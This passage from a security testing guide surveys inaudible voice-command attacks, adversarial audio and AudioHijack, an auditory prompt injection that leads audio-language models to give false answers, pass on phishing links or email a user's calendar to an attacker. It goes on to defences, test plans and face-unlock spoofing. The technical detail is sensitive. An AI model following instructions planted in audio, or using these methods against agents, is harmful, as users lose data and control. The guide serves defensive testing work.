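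The owner's row has the firmest evidence, but in both cases the owner mostly gains material for attacking someone else. The top row should therefore be tested next, and the tests would be cheap. For SafetyCore, a team could alter a few hundred ordinary-sized photographs, send them between two current phones, and count false alarms and misses separately. For Apple's filter, the team could text a larger set of messages, with and without zero-width characters, to an iPhone set up for India and record which folder each one reaches.

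## Testing a voice device against commands people cannot hear

Neither of those assessments tested an attacker near the device, who can say a command aloud but risks being noticed. Since 2017, researchers have used ultrasound (sound above about 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing), lasers and vibrations in a table top to send commands that a microphone picks up but people cannot hear. These attacks exploit a weakness in the microphone's hardware. They differ from altering a recording to mislead the speech model, because the model transcribes the command correctly.

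### How silent sound turns into speech

A microphone should produce a voltage proportional to the incoming sound, s. Real microphones and their amplifiers also respond slightly to the square of the sound. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, modelled the output as:

output = A × s + B × s²

The attacker starts with a recorded command, m, and uses it to vary the loudness of a steady ultrasonic tone, cos(wt):

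s = (1 + m) × cos(wt)

All of this sound lies close to the tone's frequency, so people can't hear it. Because cos²(wt) equals ½ + ½ cos(2wt), squaring the sound gives:

s² = ½ + m + ½m² + ½(1 + m)² × cos(2wt)

The second term on the right is the command, back at the frequencies of ordinary speech. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, including the original ultrasound and the last term, which is at twice the tone's frequency. A capacitor blocks the constant ½. The converter then receives B × (m + ½m²), which is the command plus some distortion. If m is a 1 kHz tone with a peak of 0.5, the distortion adds a 2 kHz tone one-eighth as strong, so the command stays recognisable.

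Software can't simply filter out the command, because it works on the converter's digital output. By then the command occupies the same frequencies as the owner's voice, so filtering it out would remove the voice too. The ultrasonic tone that would reveal the attack is often gone as well. A filter would have to act before the sound reaches the component with the squared response.

The squaring also explains the short range. In open air, doubling the distance halves a sound's strength, and the recovered command falls to a quarter because it depends on the square of that strength. Attackers therefore need a loud source. Zhang and colleagues measured 125 decibels at 10 centimetres from their loudspeaker, a level that would be painful if people could hear it.

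### From a laboratory bench to a television

DolphinAttack worked on nearly all of the 16 devices tested, with assistants including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. The longest distance for a command was 1.75 metres on an iPhone 4s and 1.65 metres on an Amazon Echo, but only 18 centimetres on an iPhone 7 Plus. Both iPhones ran Siri, so the difference comes mostly from their audio hardware. A portable version, made from a phone and less than $3 of extra parts, worked at up to 27 centimetres. *Inaudible Voice Commands*, also from 2017, reported success on every attempt against an Android phone at 3 metres and on 80% of attempts against an Echo at 2 metres.

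Light can also produce a signal in a microphone. Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, varied the brightness of a laser beam in step with a recorded command and aimed it at the microphone's opening. The attack became public in November 2019. *Researchers Use Laser Light Commands to Hack Smart Devices* gives a range of 50 metres for most smart speakers, 10 metres for iPhones and 5 metres for Android phones. Only a Google Home and a first-generation Echo responded at 110 metres. According to the researchers' website, Light Commands, the attack worked through glass windows, and it opened doors with smart locks and started vehicles.

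SurfingAttack, published in 2020, sent ultrasound through the table on which a phone was lying. The attacker needed a transmitter attached to the table but no clear path through the air. The attack could first turn down the assistant's volume so that the phone's owner would not hear the replies.

In 2023, Xia, Chen and Xu showed in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* that inaudible commands can be sent without special equipment. They used frequencies between 16 and 22 kHz, which many ordinary loudspeakers can reproduce but most adults hear poorly or not at all. A victim's own phone, laptop or television can therefore play the command from a web page, an app or a video. Playing the command through a second device worked against 16 of the 17 devices tested. Playing it through the target's own loudspeaker worked against ten, and only three of those, all iPhones, could be attacked without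 an audible reply.

*SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sent commands to phones through tables. Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which smears the command. To offset this, the team estimated the distance to the phone from the sound of someone putting it down, then adjusted the command. They also cloned the owner's voice from recordings. The median activation rate was above 89.8% on each of six phones, compared with 74% at most for SurfingAttack in the same tests. Once the assistant was listening, at least 82.8% of commands worked. The tests used five speakers and only table materials that had also been used to train the system, so the attack may work less often on other tables.

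*Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary loudspeakers to deliver much longer instructions than earlier attacks could. The system measures how loudspeakers and microphones distort the hidden sound and corrects for it in advance. With background noise of 50 to 60 decibels, the software transcribing the recordings got only 2% to 4% of words wrong. The score for how often language models complied with the hidden instructions barely fell between 1 and 4 metres, although the hidden signal must have weakened. In a listening test, 32 adults did no better than chance at telling whether a recording contained the hidden sound.

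This is good evidence that the sound channel works, but much weaker evidence that an attacker can control an assistant. In the main tests, Ling and colleagues recorded the sound on an iPhone or another device, transcribed it with a cloud service and gave the text to a language model. The command did not have to wake Siri, pass a voice check or start a tool call. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) went further by testing hidden audio instructions against AI agents. Listeners rarely noticed the ultrasonic version, but it required a power amplifier and a specialist loudspeaker.

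| Attack | Path to the microphone | Longest range reported | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack, 2017 | Ultrasound through air | 1.75 m | An ultrasonic loudspeaker with a clear path |
| Light Commands, 2019 | Laser beam | 110 m for two speakers; 10 m for iPhones | A view of the microphone and careful aim |
| SurfingAttack, 2020 | Ultrasound through a table | 1.1 m on wood, in the 2025 tests | A transmitter fixed to the table |
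| NUIT, 2023 | Near-ultrasound from an ordinary loudspeaker | 4.6 m from a television to one phone | A victim who plays the audio at high volume |
| SUAD, 2025 | Ultrasound through a table | 1.58 m on wood | A transmitter, and recordings of the owner |
| Sirens' Whisper, 2026 | Near-ultrasound from an ordinary loudspeaker | 4 m, the farthest tested | A loudspeaker in the room |

The ranges are not directly comparable because the two figures in the table are the distances at which half the commands still worked, while Xia and colleagues required 80% to work.

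### What gets in the attacker's way

When played from a Samsung television, the near-ultrasound attack reached an Echo Dot 3.5 metres away but an iPhone XR only 35 centimetres away. When played from a phone, its range was usually under 10 centimetres. Xia and colleagues think Siri is harder to reach because it checks the wake word against the owner's voice, and a distorted copy fails that check.

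A clear path matters for lasers and airborne ultrasound. In the 2025 tests, objects on the table weakened DolphinAttack but made little difference to attacks that travelled through the table. The near-ultrasound attacks need less precise aiming. In Ling and colleagues' tests, the compliance score fell only from 0.78 to 0.70 at 90 degrees to the microphone.

Volume and noise both limit attacks that use the victim's own loudspeaker. The volume had to be at least 70% to 80% of the maximum, depending on the device. Commands sent from a second device succeeded 100% of the time in a quiet room but 40% of the time in café-like noise. Some compressed audio formats remove the high frequencies. Against Siri, MP3 files always failed, but AAC files worked on the vulnerable devices. Xia and colleagues ran their attacks from their own files and web page, so an assessor worried about a particular video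 service should check whether the signal survives its compression.

When a device plays the attack through its own loudspeaker, the command must also be short, because assistants mute or lower the sound when they detect the wake word. The shortest delay before this happened was 0.77 seconds, and the whole command had to fit within it. "Open the door" fitted, but a request in Spanish to send a text asking for money took 2 seconds and failed.

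An assistant's spoken replies can alert the owner to an attack, but the attacker may be able to silence them. On the iPhones tested in 2023, Siri's voice had a separate volume control, so an attacker could turn down the replies and keep the loudspeaker loud enough to continue the attack.

A voice profile means the attacker has to prepare more. In 2017, 35 of 89 synthetic voices woke a copy of Siri trained on a different synthetic voice. Liu and colleagues' cloned voices did much better. Xia and colleagues found that assistants checked the voice only on the wake word and accepted the command that followed from anyone, so the check gives those assistants no protection once the owner has woken them.

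Published studies of these attacks have largely not measured the effect of a locked screen. Xia and colleagues list noise, distance and volume among their standard test settings, but not whether the phone was locked. Zhang and colleagues started the assistant by hand before testing commands, so that they could test recognition separately from activation. Neither paper shows how many of the successful commands would have worked on a locked phone.

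### What hardware and software can do

A filter works best in front of the amplifier, before the squared response can recreate the command. Zhang and colleagues suggested a microphone that ignores ultrasound, or a circuit that detects the ultrasonic signal and subtracts the hidden command. *MetaGuardian* (2025) notes that changing commercial microphones or attaching external filters is difficult, and proposes a specially structured acoustic material instead.

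The iPhone 6 Plus resisted these attacks by accident. It has a low-gain amplifier, which amplifies sound less, and its response stayed proportional to the incoming sound up to 115 decibels, compared with 73 on the iPhone X. The low gain also made Siri worse at detecting quiet speech. When the researchers played a soft voice from 50 centimetres away, the iPhone 6 Plus woke 10% of the time and the iPhone X every time. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may be why Apple moved to high-gain amplifiers.

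Later phones can still pick up commands that people cannot hear. The 2025 attack worked on a Samsung S24, and in 2026 Ling and colleagues recovered hidden speech from an iPhone 14 Pro. Neither study included a phone released in 2025 or 2026, so the newest models need separate tests.

Laser attacks need a different defense. SPQR Lab's *Light Commands*, a poster from the same research group, says that manufacturers will need to consider new microphone designs and that the physical cause is still under study. A cover over the microphone opening blocks some of the light, but *Light Commands* (2019), a blog post about the attack, warns that an attacker can increase the laser's power. A speaker with several microphones could also check whether all of them received a command, since a voice in the room reaches every microphone while a narrow beam may hit only one.

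Software can look for traces that the attack leaves. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on one such trace, distortion, and it sorted all 14 test recordings correctly. Only seven of those were attacks, so the true detection rate could be as low as 65%. Xia and colleagues compared the speech in a recording with any near-ultrasound it contained. If squaring the near-ultrasound signal reproduces the speech, the command is probably fake. In a simulation outside the assistant, this method made no mistakes on 300 recordings.

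Xia and colleagues say that their check would work on any existing device, but 2026 measurements by Ling and colleagues contradict this. Of the three devices measured, only a Redmi phone kept the near-ultrasound in its recordings. The iPhone 14 Pro and a separate microphone filtered it out after the squared response had already produced the hidden command, so their recordings contained the command but not the near-ultrasound that would have been evidence of the attack.

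Liu and colleagues' defence disrupts the command instead of detecting it. The phone's loudspeaker continuously plays a quiet 18 kHz signal. When an attack arrives, its steady tone mixes with this signal inside the microphone, producing interference that garbles the command. At 50 centimetres, the defence blocked over 98% of attempts with each of three attacks, and ordinary commands still worked. A manufacturer would have to check the effect on battery life and on people with good hearing, since Zhang and colleagues avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear them.

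Limits on what the assistant may do are easier to deploy because they don't depend on the microphone. Owners can turn Siri off for a locked iPhone, and Alexa asks for a spoken code before it unlocks a door. An attacker who has overheard the code can include it in a hidden command. A face, fingerprint or passcode check on the phone is stronger because the attacker can't pass it using sound. These rules vary by product, region and software version, so a tester should record what the device under test actually does.

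### A test plan

Testing should begin with an ordinary voice, because if a stranger speaking aloud can't make the device open a door, a hidden recording of that stranger can't either. This test needs no ultrasonic equipment and checks the device's most important rules. Hidden-sound tests come next and show whether an attack can go unnoticed. They belong in a closed room, on the team's own devices, with a harmless command such as asking the time.

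| Test | Positions and settings | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | A stranger, then a recording of the owner, at 1 m; device unlocked, locked, and locked with the assistant turned off | When locked, the device doesn't read or send messages, make calls, open web pages or change settings; doors and payments need a face, finger or passcode every time |
| Sound from the device itself | Volume at 50%, 80% and 100%; quiet room | No hidden command starts an action |
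| Sound from another device | A phone, a laptop and a television at 25 cm, 1 m, 2 m and 4 m; the same three volumes; front and side | No hidden command starts an action |
| Ultrasound through air and tables | Specialist equipment at 20, 50 and 90 cm; wood and glass tables; face up and face down | No activation in normal positions; any exception has a written limit on what it can do |
| Replies | Assistant volume turned to its lowest setting by voice | The screen or a light still shows that the assistant acted, and the history records the command |
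| Normal use | A soft voice at 50 cm and 2 m, with each defence on and off | The defence causes no meaningful drop in the wake rate |

The team should repeat the hidden-sound tests with a recording of the owner's voice. Otherwise, a pass may only mean that the device rejected the wrong speaker. The team should also test commands given just after the owner wakes the assistant, because the voice check has already passed by then. A smart speaker near a window needs either a laser test by a specialist laboratory or a place where nobody outside can see its microphones.

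Showing that the true success rate is below 1% for a given combination of settings takes about 380 failed attempts in a row. Testing every combination that often would be slow, so the team can make 20 attempts on each to find the one where attacks succeed most often, then run the full number on that one.

Loud ultrasound can be hazardous even when nobody hears it. Ling and colleagues kept their ultrasound to about 70 decibels at 1 metre, well below the 100-decibel exposure guideline they cite. Anyone using more powerful equipment should measure the sound level first and keep people and animals out of the room.

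A buyer without a laboratory can still run the spoken test when the device arrives, by asking it to open the door, make a payment and send a message while the screen is locked. For near-ultrasound attacks, *Researchers reveal inaudible cyber-attacks on voice assistant devices*, a statement from the researchers' university, the University of Texas at San Antonio, recommends earphones, because their sound is too weak to reach the microphone. Earphones protect a phone from attacks played through its own loudspeaker but not from those played through a television across the room. If the device opens the door for a stranger's voice, the owner should remove the lock from the assistant's control until the manufacturer adds a check that sound alone can't satisfy.

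## Testing speech models against altered recordings

Adversarial audio is a recording that an attacker has altered so that a model responds to words nobody spoke. People can hear the recording, unlike commands sent by ultrasound or laser. It can be a song, a podcast or a voice message, so the victim may play or upload it without suspecting anything.

### Forcing a chosen transcript

The older target is the speech recogniser. With x and d standing for the recording and the attacker's change, as they did for pictures, the attacker looks for the smallest d that makes the recogniser output a chosen transcript, t. A transcript jumps from one string of letters to another, which gives the attacker no gradient to follow, so in practice they minimise a sum:

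size(d) + c × loss(x + d, t)

The loss is low when the recogniser assigns a high probability to the target transcript t, and c sets how much matching t counts relative to keeping the change to the recording small. Once the recogniser outputs t, the attacker can lower the limit on the size of the change and continue.

Altering a recording so that a speech recogniser outputs a chosen command is harder than hiding a stop sign from an image recogniser, because the attacker has to control a whole sentence. A recogniser that outputs a letter or a blank 50 times a second produces 100 outputs during a two-second command, and nearly all of them have to be what the attacker wants. But two seconds of sound at 16,000 values a second gives the attacker 32,000 values to adjust.

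*Hidden Voice Commands*, a 2016 paper by Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, described commands that sounded like noise to people but that phones recognised. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) noted that such attacks often depended heavily on white-box knowledge of one particular model. The strange noise may also make a listener suspicious.

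In 2018, Carlini and Wagner showed that they could alter an ordinary recording so that DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, output any phrase they chose. The altered recording was more than 99.9% similar to the original. They had the model's parameters and fed it the altered files directly. The files stopped working when played through a loudspeaker.

*CommanderSong*, also from 2018, hid commands in songs and allowed for the noise that loudspeakers and microphones add, so that some of the songs worked when played aloud. *Devil's Whisper* (2020) attacked commercial recognisers without access to their parameters. It used about 1,500 queries to build a rough imitation of a commercial recogniser, then combined it with an unrelated open model. For 98% of the commands tried on Google Assistant, Google Home, Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana, it produced at least one recording that worked, but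 this figure doesn't show how often a given recording would work. The 2023 survey mentioned in the first section found commercial assistants more resistant than this literature suggested.

### What a room does to the attack

When an altered recording is played aloud, the loudspeaker, room and microphone all change the sound before it reaches the model. For example, if an echo off a wall travels 17 centimetres further than the direct sound, it arrives half a millisecond late. If the echo is 60% as strong as the direct sound, it reduces a 1 kHz tone to 40% of its direct strength, because the delay is half a cycle, and raises a 2 kHz tone to 160%, because the delay is a full cycle. Recognisers can still transcribe ordinary speech because they are trained on recordings made in many rooms, but the attacker's change stops working because it depends on an exact balance between thousands of small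 adjustments.

An attacker can counter these distortions by simulating them while calculating the change, much as an attacker on a picture filter can plan for compression. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. They optimised a few seconds of noise to make Qwen2-Audio, an open large audio-language model, output sentences such as a wake phrase followed by an order to delete calendar events. When they fed the files directly into the model, the attack worked in all 12 settings they tried.

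They then played the noise through a laptop's loudspeaker, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model.

| Distortions simulated while calculating the noise | Success after playback |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Shifts in timing | 0% |
| Shifts in timing and background noise | 0% |
| Shifts in timing and missing frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Removing random frequency bands during the calculation seems to account for most of the difference. This fits the echo example, because the attack could no longer rely on any narrow band arriving intact.

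The 100% success rate comes from ten answers that the model generated from different random starting points, which is much weaker evidence than ten different recordings in ten rooms. The researchers counted a success when the target words appeared in the model's output. The iPhone served only as a recorder, so the sound did not have to pass a wake-word detector, and no software carried out a command. The researchers also allowed the noise to reach 10% of the file's maximum amplitude, which people would probably hear, and they reported no listening test. Still, the failure of adversarial audio in a room in 2018 is an old result and no longer a good reason to dismiss these attacks.

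The same paper describes a simpler attack, which plays noise while the user speaks so that the model misrecognises the request. The model's word error rate was 55% with this noise and 21% with random noise of similar strength. A user would usually notice that the assistant had misunderstood, so the attack is more of a nuisance than a way to steal anything.

### AudioHijack and the recording as a source of instructions

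An attacker targeting a large audio-language model no longer needs to force a particular transcript, only to manipulate the model's reply and any tool call that follows from it. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) presents an attack of this kind called AudioHijack.

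The attacker in these tests is a third party who controls only the recording. The attacker can neither see nor change the user's request, which might be to summarise a meeting or identify a piece of music. The attacker might be another participant in the meeting or someone who posted the music online. An agent that fetches audio from messages and web pages by itself could pick up the recording without the user choosing it.

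AudioHijack makes the model begin its reply with a sentence the attacker has chosen, such as an agreement to send an email. A language model continues from the text it has already produced, so it tends to act on that sentence as if the user had asked for it. The attack uses this method because listeners can easily hear a spoken instruction mixed into the recording, and such an instruction works only on models that follow spoken instructions.

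Some models made the gradient harder to calculate by converting sound into discrete tokens. These models compute a feature for each slice of sound and replace it with the nearest entry in a fixed list. If the entries are 0 and 1, a feature of 0.40 becomes 0. It still becomes 0 if the attacker nudges it to 0.45, so the output doesn't show that the feature moved closer to 1. AudioHijack calculates the gradient as if the model had blended the entries according to their distance from the feature. With one simple way of blending, the nudge raises the weight on entry 1 from 0.45 to 0.475, so the attacker can see that it helped. The model still receives a real token at each step. Four of the 13 models tested used discrete tokens, one of them along with continuous features.

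The attacker also doesn't know what the user will ask, so the researchers computed each altered recording using 100 requests and tested it on 100 others. They noticed that when attacks failed, the model's attention (the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next word) had shifted from the recording to the user's request. They therefore added a term to the calculation that rewards attention to the recording. On one model, altered recordings prepared for a single request caused the intended behaviour on 18% to 65% of new requests, and those prepared for many requests did so on more than 77%.

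Adding a small change to every value in a recording produces a faint electronic hiss that listeners may notice. AudioHijack instead cuts the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and passes each through its own short echo filter, which starts as the measured echo of a real room. It then adjusts the filters, with a penalty for departing from the real echo, so the result sounds like the same recording made in a slightly echoing room.

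### What the 79% to 96% measures

The six kinds of misbehaviour were claiming to hear nothing, refusing the request, giving false information, passing on a phishing link, taking on a different persona and misusing tools. For the first five, Chen and colleagues ran 13,000 trials on the 13 models and used three other language models to judge whether each reply showed the behaviour the attacker intended. Average success ranged from 84% to 94% across the five kinds. Success was much lower on SpeechGPT, at 15% to 42%, probably because its list of only 1,000 tokens left the attacker few ways to adjust the sound.

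Only three of the 13 models could use tools, and the abstract's range of 79% to 96% comes from those three. Attacks meant to start a web search succeeded 96% of the time on average. A two-step attack that reads the user's calendar and emails it to the attacker averaged 79%, with 95% for Ultravox, 83% for Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% for Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, which stopped the attack.

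These models are close to what a phone could run. Voxtral-Mini has 3 billion parameters, Phi-4-Multimodal has 5 billion, and Google's Gemma-3n, another of the 13, has 2 billion. Preparing a one-minute clip to attack Gemma-3n took only 32 minutes on two graphics processors. In a ten-minute clip, the attack worked 58% of the time when it altered only 15 seconds and 89% of the time when it altered 30 seconds.

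The evidence on stealth is weaker. Chen and colleagues measured the difference between the altered recordings and their references, which was at least 28.6 decibels below the sound itself, or about one seven-hundredth of its power. But each reference was the original with natural echo added, so the figure doesn't include the change made by the echo. Altered speech scored 3.16 on an automatic estimate of listening quality, on a scale that ends at about 4.5, compared with 2.23 for the best ordinary method. The researchers did not test the recordings on human listeners. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* calls the sounds "completely undetectable to the human ear", but nobody has shown this.

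### Commercial agents, and the assistants nobody tested

Chen and colleagues took altered recordings that had worked on open models and sent them to three commercial models, one through Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. The researchers gave these models the same four tools as before, for searching the web, downloading files, reading a calendar and sending email.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Azure, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral-Mini | Mistral, Voxtral-Small |
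|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| False information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Changed persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Tool misuse | 58% | 65% | 41% |

Each figure comes from 50 recordings that had already succeeded locally, so the rate for a fresh recording would probably be lower. The 58% for tool misuse on Azure has a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 71%. The first two columns show an attack on the open version of the same model or a close relative. Voxtral-Small is a harder test because the attacker prepared the recordings on Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder (the part that turns sound into features) but a different language model.

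AudioHijack therefore needs the parameters of the target or of a closely related model. Keeping those parameters secret may still protect a company less than it expects. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) manipulated Qwen2-Audio without any access to its language model, and the same alteration worked across different recordings and speakers. They tested only one model, but if their result holds more widely, attackers could manipulate a system with a secret language model using only the published encoder it was built on.

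Chen and colleagues write that they examined standalone models and simple voice agents, not integrated platforms or devices. They fed files to the models directly and did not test Siri, Gemini or Alexa+. The paper does not show that a podcast playing in a kitchen can control a smart speaker, although Futurism opens with that scenario. In a real attempt, the sound would need to work even after being played aloud in a room, as it did for Sadasivan and colleagues, and then get past the wake word and any confirmation the assistant requires.

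The researchers reported their findings to Microsoft and Mistral. According to Futurism, Mistral did not answer a request for comment from *IEEE Spectrum*. Microsoft thanked the researchers, described the study as "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself" and pointed to tools and guidance that developers can use to add layers of protection. Microsoft is right that the researchers didn't attack a finished product. Its response leaves protection to product developers and mentions no change to the model.

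### Defences that barely helped and one that did

Chen and colleagues tried adapting defences made for text, and Sadasivan and colleagues tried cleaning the sound. Their results are not directly comparable, because Chen's team attacked with altered recordings fed directly to the model, while Sadasivan's team attacked mostly with noise played in a room.

| Defence | How it works | Measured effect | Tested by |
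|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the model's instructions | Describes the attack and gives examples | Success fell by less than 7 percentage points, except for refusals and phishing links | Chen and colleagues |
| Self-check | The model reviews whether its answer fits the request | Caught 28% of attacks; flagged 4% of normal answers | Chen and colleagues |
| Distorting the recording and comparing outputs | Looks for unusually large changes | Little better than guessing | Chen and colleagues |
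| Hiding some audio tokens and comparing outputs | The same idea, inside the model | At the balanced setting, 21% to 36% errors of each kind | Chen and colleagues |
| Inspecting attention | Looks for replies that depend too much on the recording | Caught 93% of attacks; 98% of its alarms were correct | Chen and colleagues |
| Noise reduction | Removes steady background sound | Stopped played noise only at full strength | Sadasivan and colleagues |
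| Compression with a neural codec | Encodes and rebuilds the sound | Stopped all the played noise | Sadasivan and colleagues |

Written warnings also failed in tests by Sadasivan and colleagues. They told the model to ignore background noise, but the played noise still produced the wake phrase every time. The self-check did better on openly malicious replies, but it mostly missed replies that claimed to hear nothing or refused the request, since those look like ordinary failures.

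Inspecting attention gave the best detection, but an attacker who knows about it can adapt. When the researchers changed their own attack to affect attention less, its success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points, while the share of attacks detected fell from 93% to 69%. False alarms are also a problem in normal use. If half the test recordings were altered and half were clean, the detector's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.9% of the clean ones. Where one recording in 1,000 is an attack, that makes about 20 false alarms for each attack caught. The check also requires access to the model's internal values, which most developers who rent a model don't have.

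Neural compression looks promising because it is simple to put in front of a model. EnCodec, the codec tested, also stopped the original noise files at every setting except the highest quality, where half of the attempts still worked. But the noise was not designed to survive compression, and Sadasivan and colleagues expect an informed attacker to account for it. They did not measure how much compression harms recognition of ordinary speech. Neither team tried a neural codec against AudioHijack's echo-like changes.

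*SARSteer* (2025) addresses a different problem, in which the user is the attacker and asks for harmful content through sound. It steers the model's internal values towards refusing such requests. On Kimi-Audio, it cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 58% to 10% and of another from 14% to 6%, with 50 samples each. An instruction to email a calendar looks harmless, so a defence that recognises harmful requests may well let it through.

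### A test protocol

The team should prepare the attack on the exact model that ships, using its parameters, because an outsider may get a copy of that model or a closely related one. A team that rents a model can't do this, and should use the most closely related open model or one with the same audio encoder. A failed attack is then weaker evidence that the rented model is safe, because the substitute may not have been similar enough. The earlier checks for model tampering still apply, because a tampered speech model can produce a false transcript from an unaltered recording. *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (Zorz, 2026) describes a speech model with a backdoor that produces a false transcript when it receives one particular voice.

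Direct-file trials come first because they are easy to run and show the worst case for uploaded recordings. The team should repeat them after sending the files through the messaging and video services that users rely on. For over-the-air trials, the team should play the recordings from a phone, a laptop and a television at several distances in at least two rooms, and use the product's own microphones and sound processing. The attack should allow for echo, noise and missing frequency bands. In the experiment with the laptop and the iPhone, an attack without that preparation would have had a 0% success rate, and the product would have passed the test.

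The test must not include requests that were used to prepare the altered recording. Someone who hasn't seen those requests should write the test requests, including short and long ones, typed and spoken, from several speakers. The team should also test a recording prepared on many requests, because one prepared on a single request fails on most others and makes the product look safer than it is.

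Testing the same altered recording with many requests adds less evidence than the number of trials suggests. If a team tries 20 altered recordings with 50 requests each, and five recordings work every time while the rest never do, the success rate is 25%. The 95% interval is 22% to 28% if the 1,000 trials are treated as independent, but 11% to 47% if each recording counts as one trial. The wider interval is the right one for predicting whether an attacker's next recording will work.

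In a listening test, one group of people should hear single clips, some altered and some not, and say whether anything sounds odd, because a victim wouldn't have the original for comparison. A second group should compare each altered clip with the untouched original and with an ordinary echoed version. With 200 answers, guessing would usually give between 43% and 57% correct. If twenty people give ten answers each, the answers aren't fully independent, so a result near the edge of that range calls for more listeners. An attack that people notice can still do harm if nobody is in the room, so the team should keep it in its other trials.

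Unauthorised tool calls are the most important thing to count. The model's words are a poor substitute, because a model can announce an action and never start it. Chen and colleagues multiply three shares: the share of requests in which the model attempts the call, the share of attempts with valid syntax, and the share of valid attempts that run with the intended details. If 1,000 requests produce 600 attempts, of which 570 are valid and 500 run, the rate is 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.88, or about 50%. The team should report all three shares and separately count the calls that a confirmation screen blocked, because users sometimes approve these screens without reading them.

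The team should also run the same requests with the unaltered recordings. If those produce unrequested tool calls, the assistant has an ordinary reliability fault that needs fixing as well. Each trial should continue for several turns after the recording ends, because the planted sentence stays in the conversation and the model may act on it later. The team can use tools that only log what they receive, along with a test calendar and a mailbox it owns.

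A product fails the test if any altered recording makes it send data out, spend money or open a lock without the user's approval. Retraining the model or adding a detector may make attacks succeed less often, but attackers can adjust to both. Blocking recorded content from starting those actions is more dependable, and it requires the same limits an assistant needs when it reads text from strangers.

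## Judging whether a face or a voice is safe as a key

Several of the limits recommended so far require a face, fingerprint or passcode check on the phone, because sound alone can't pass one. But a face check relies on a machine-learning model that an attacker may be able to fool, and some products also accept a voice. Whether a face or voice check is good enough depends on what it unlocks.

### From a template to a decision

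When an owner sets up a face lock, a neural network turns pictures of the face into a list of numbers, called a template, which the phone stores. At each later attempt, the network produces a new list, and the phone unlocks if it is similar enough to the template. Speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person, works the same way, according to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025). One common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, as in the earlier example of disguised weights.

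Suppose the template is (0.8, 0.6), the owner's face gives (0.6, 0.8) and a stranger's gives (1, 0). Their scores against the template are 0.96 and 0.80, so a threshold of 0.9 separates them. In poor light the owner might produce (0.28, 0.96), which also scores 0.80. Lowering the threshold enough to admit the owner would also admit the stranger. Real templates have far more numbers, but lowering the threshold still reduces false rejections and increases false acceptances. Android's compatibility document for version 17 requires a false acceptance rate below 1 in 50,000 and strongly recommends rejecting the owner less than 10% of the time.

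The threshold does little against a deliberate copy. A good photograph of the owner produces nearly the same numbers as the owner's face, so a threshold strict enough to reject it would often lock the owner out. The lock needs a separate liveness check. Testers also need a separate measure, the spoof acceptance rate, which is the share of attempts with a copied face, finger or voice that a lock accepts. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* also defines an imposter acceptance rate for people who mimic the owner, for example by imitating an accent.

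### Depth sensors, plain cameras and printed photographs

Apple's Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face to build a depth map, and takes an infrared picture. A printed photograph is flat, so it lacks the depth that Face ID checks. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* says that neural networks also look for masks, and that the phone normally checks whether the person's eyes are open and directed at it. Owners can turn off this attention check, and the phone turns it off automatically if they enable the VoiceOver screen reader during set-up.

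Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock a phone with Face ID at less than 1 in 1,000,000, or up to 1 in 500,000 if the owner has enrolled two appearances. The phone allows five failed attempts, so a stranger who finds it has at most about a 1 in 200,000 chance with one appearance enrolled. The chance of a false match is higher for twins, siblings who look alike, and children under 13. 9to5Mac's *Mother shows how her iPhone X can be unlocked* describes a 10-year-old who could reliably open his mother's phone. Apple's figures cover only chance matches. Apple gives no spoof acceptance rate beside them, so they don't measure how well Face ID resists a carefully made mask.

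Many Android phones use an ordinary front camera for face recognition, and a flat picture can often unlock them. In July 2026, TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* reported that the Dutch Consumers' Association had used a photo of the owner to unlock 92 (69%) of the 133 phones it had tested since June 2023, all of which were still on sale. Three years earlier the figure was 43%. Price was a poor guide, since the €1,250 Samsung S25 Ultra failed. Apple and Google were the only brands whose phones all passed.

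The British consumer organisation Which? found similar results. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* reports that the organisation's laboratory has fooled 133 of 208 phones (64%) with a printed photo since October 2022. The share fooled was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Both organisations chose which models to test, so the percentages don't represent the phones people use, and some of the change between years may come from which models were chosen.

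Face unlock can be secure with a plain camera. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 use one and meet Android's highest biometric standard, and Samsung's Galaxy S26 series passed the Which? test that the S25 range had failed. A phone's biometric class is therefore a better guide to how secure its face unlock is than its list of sensors.

### Android's three classes

Android sorts biometric locks into three classes by how often copies succeed and how well the phone protects the matching process. All three must meet the same 1 in 50,000 limit on chance matches, so meeting it doesn't show whether a lock is strong or weak.

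| | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest spoof acceptance rate | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| Success within five tries at that rate | 30% | 67% | 83% |
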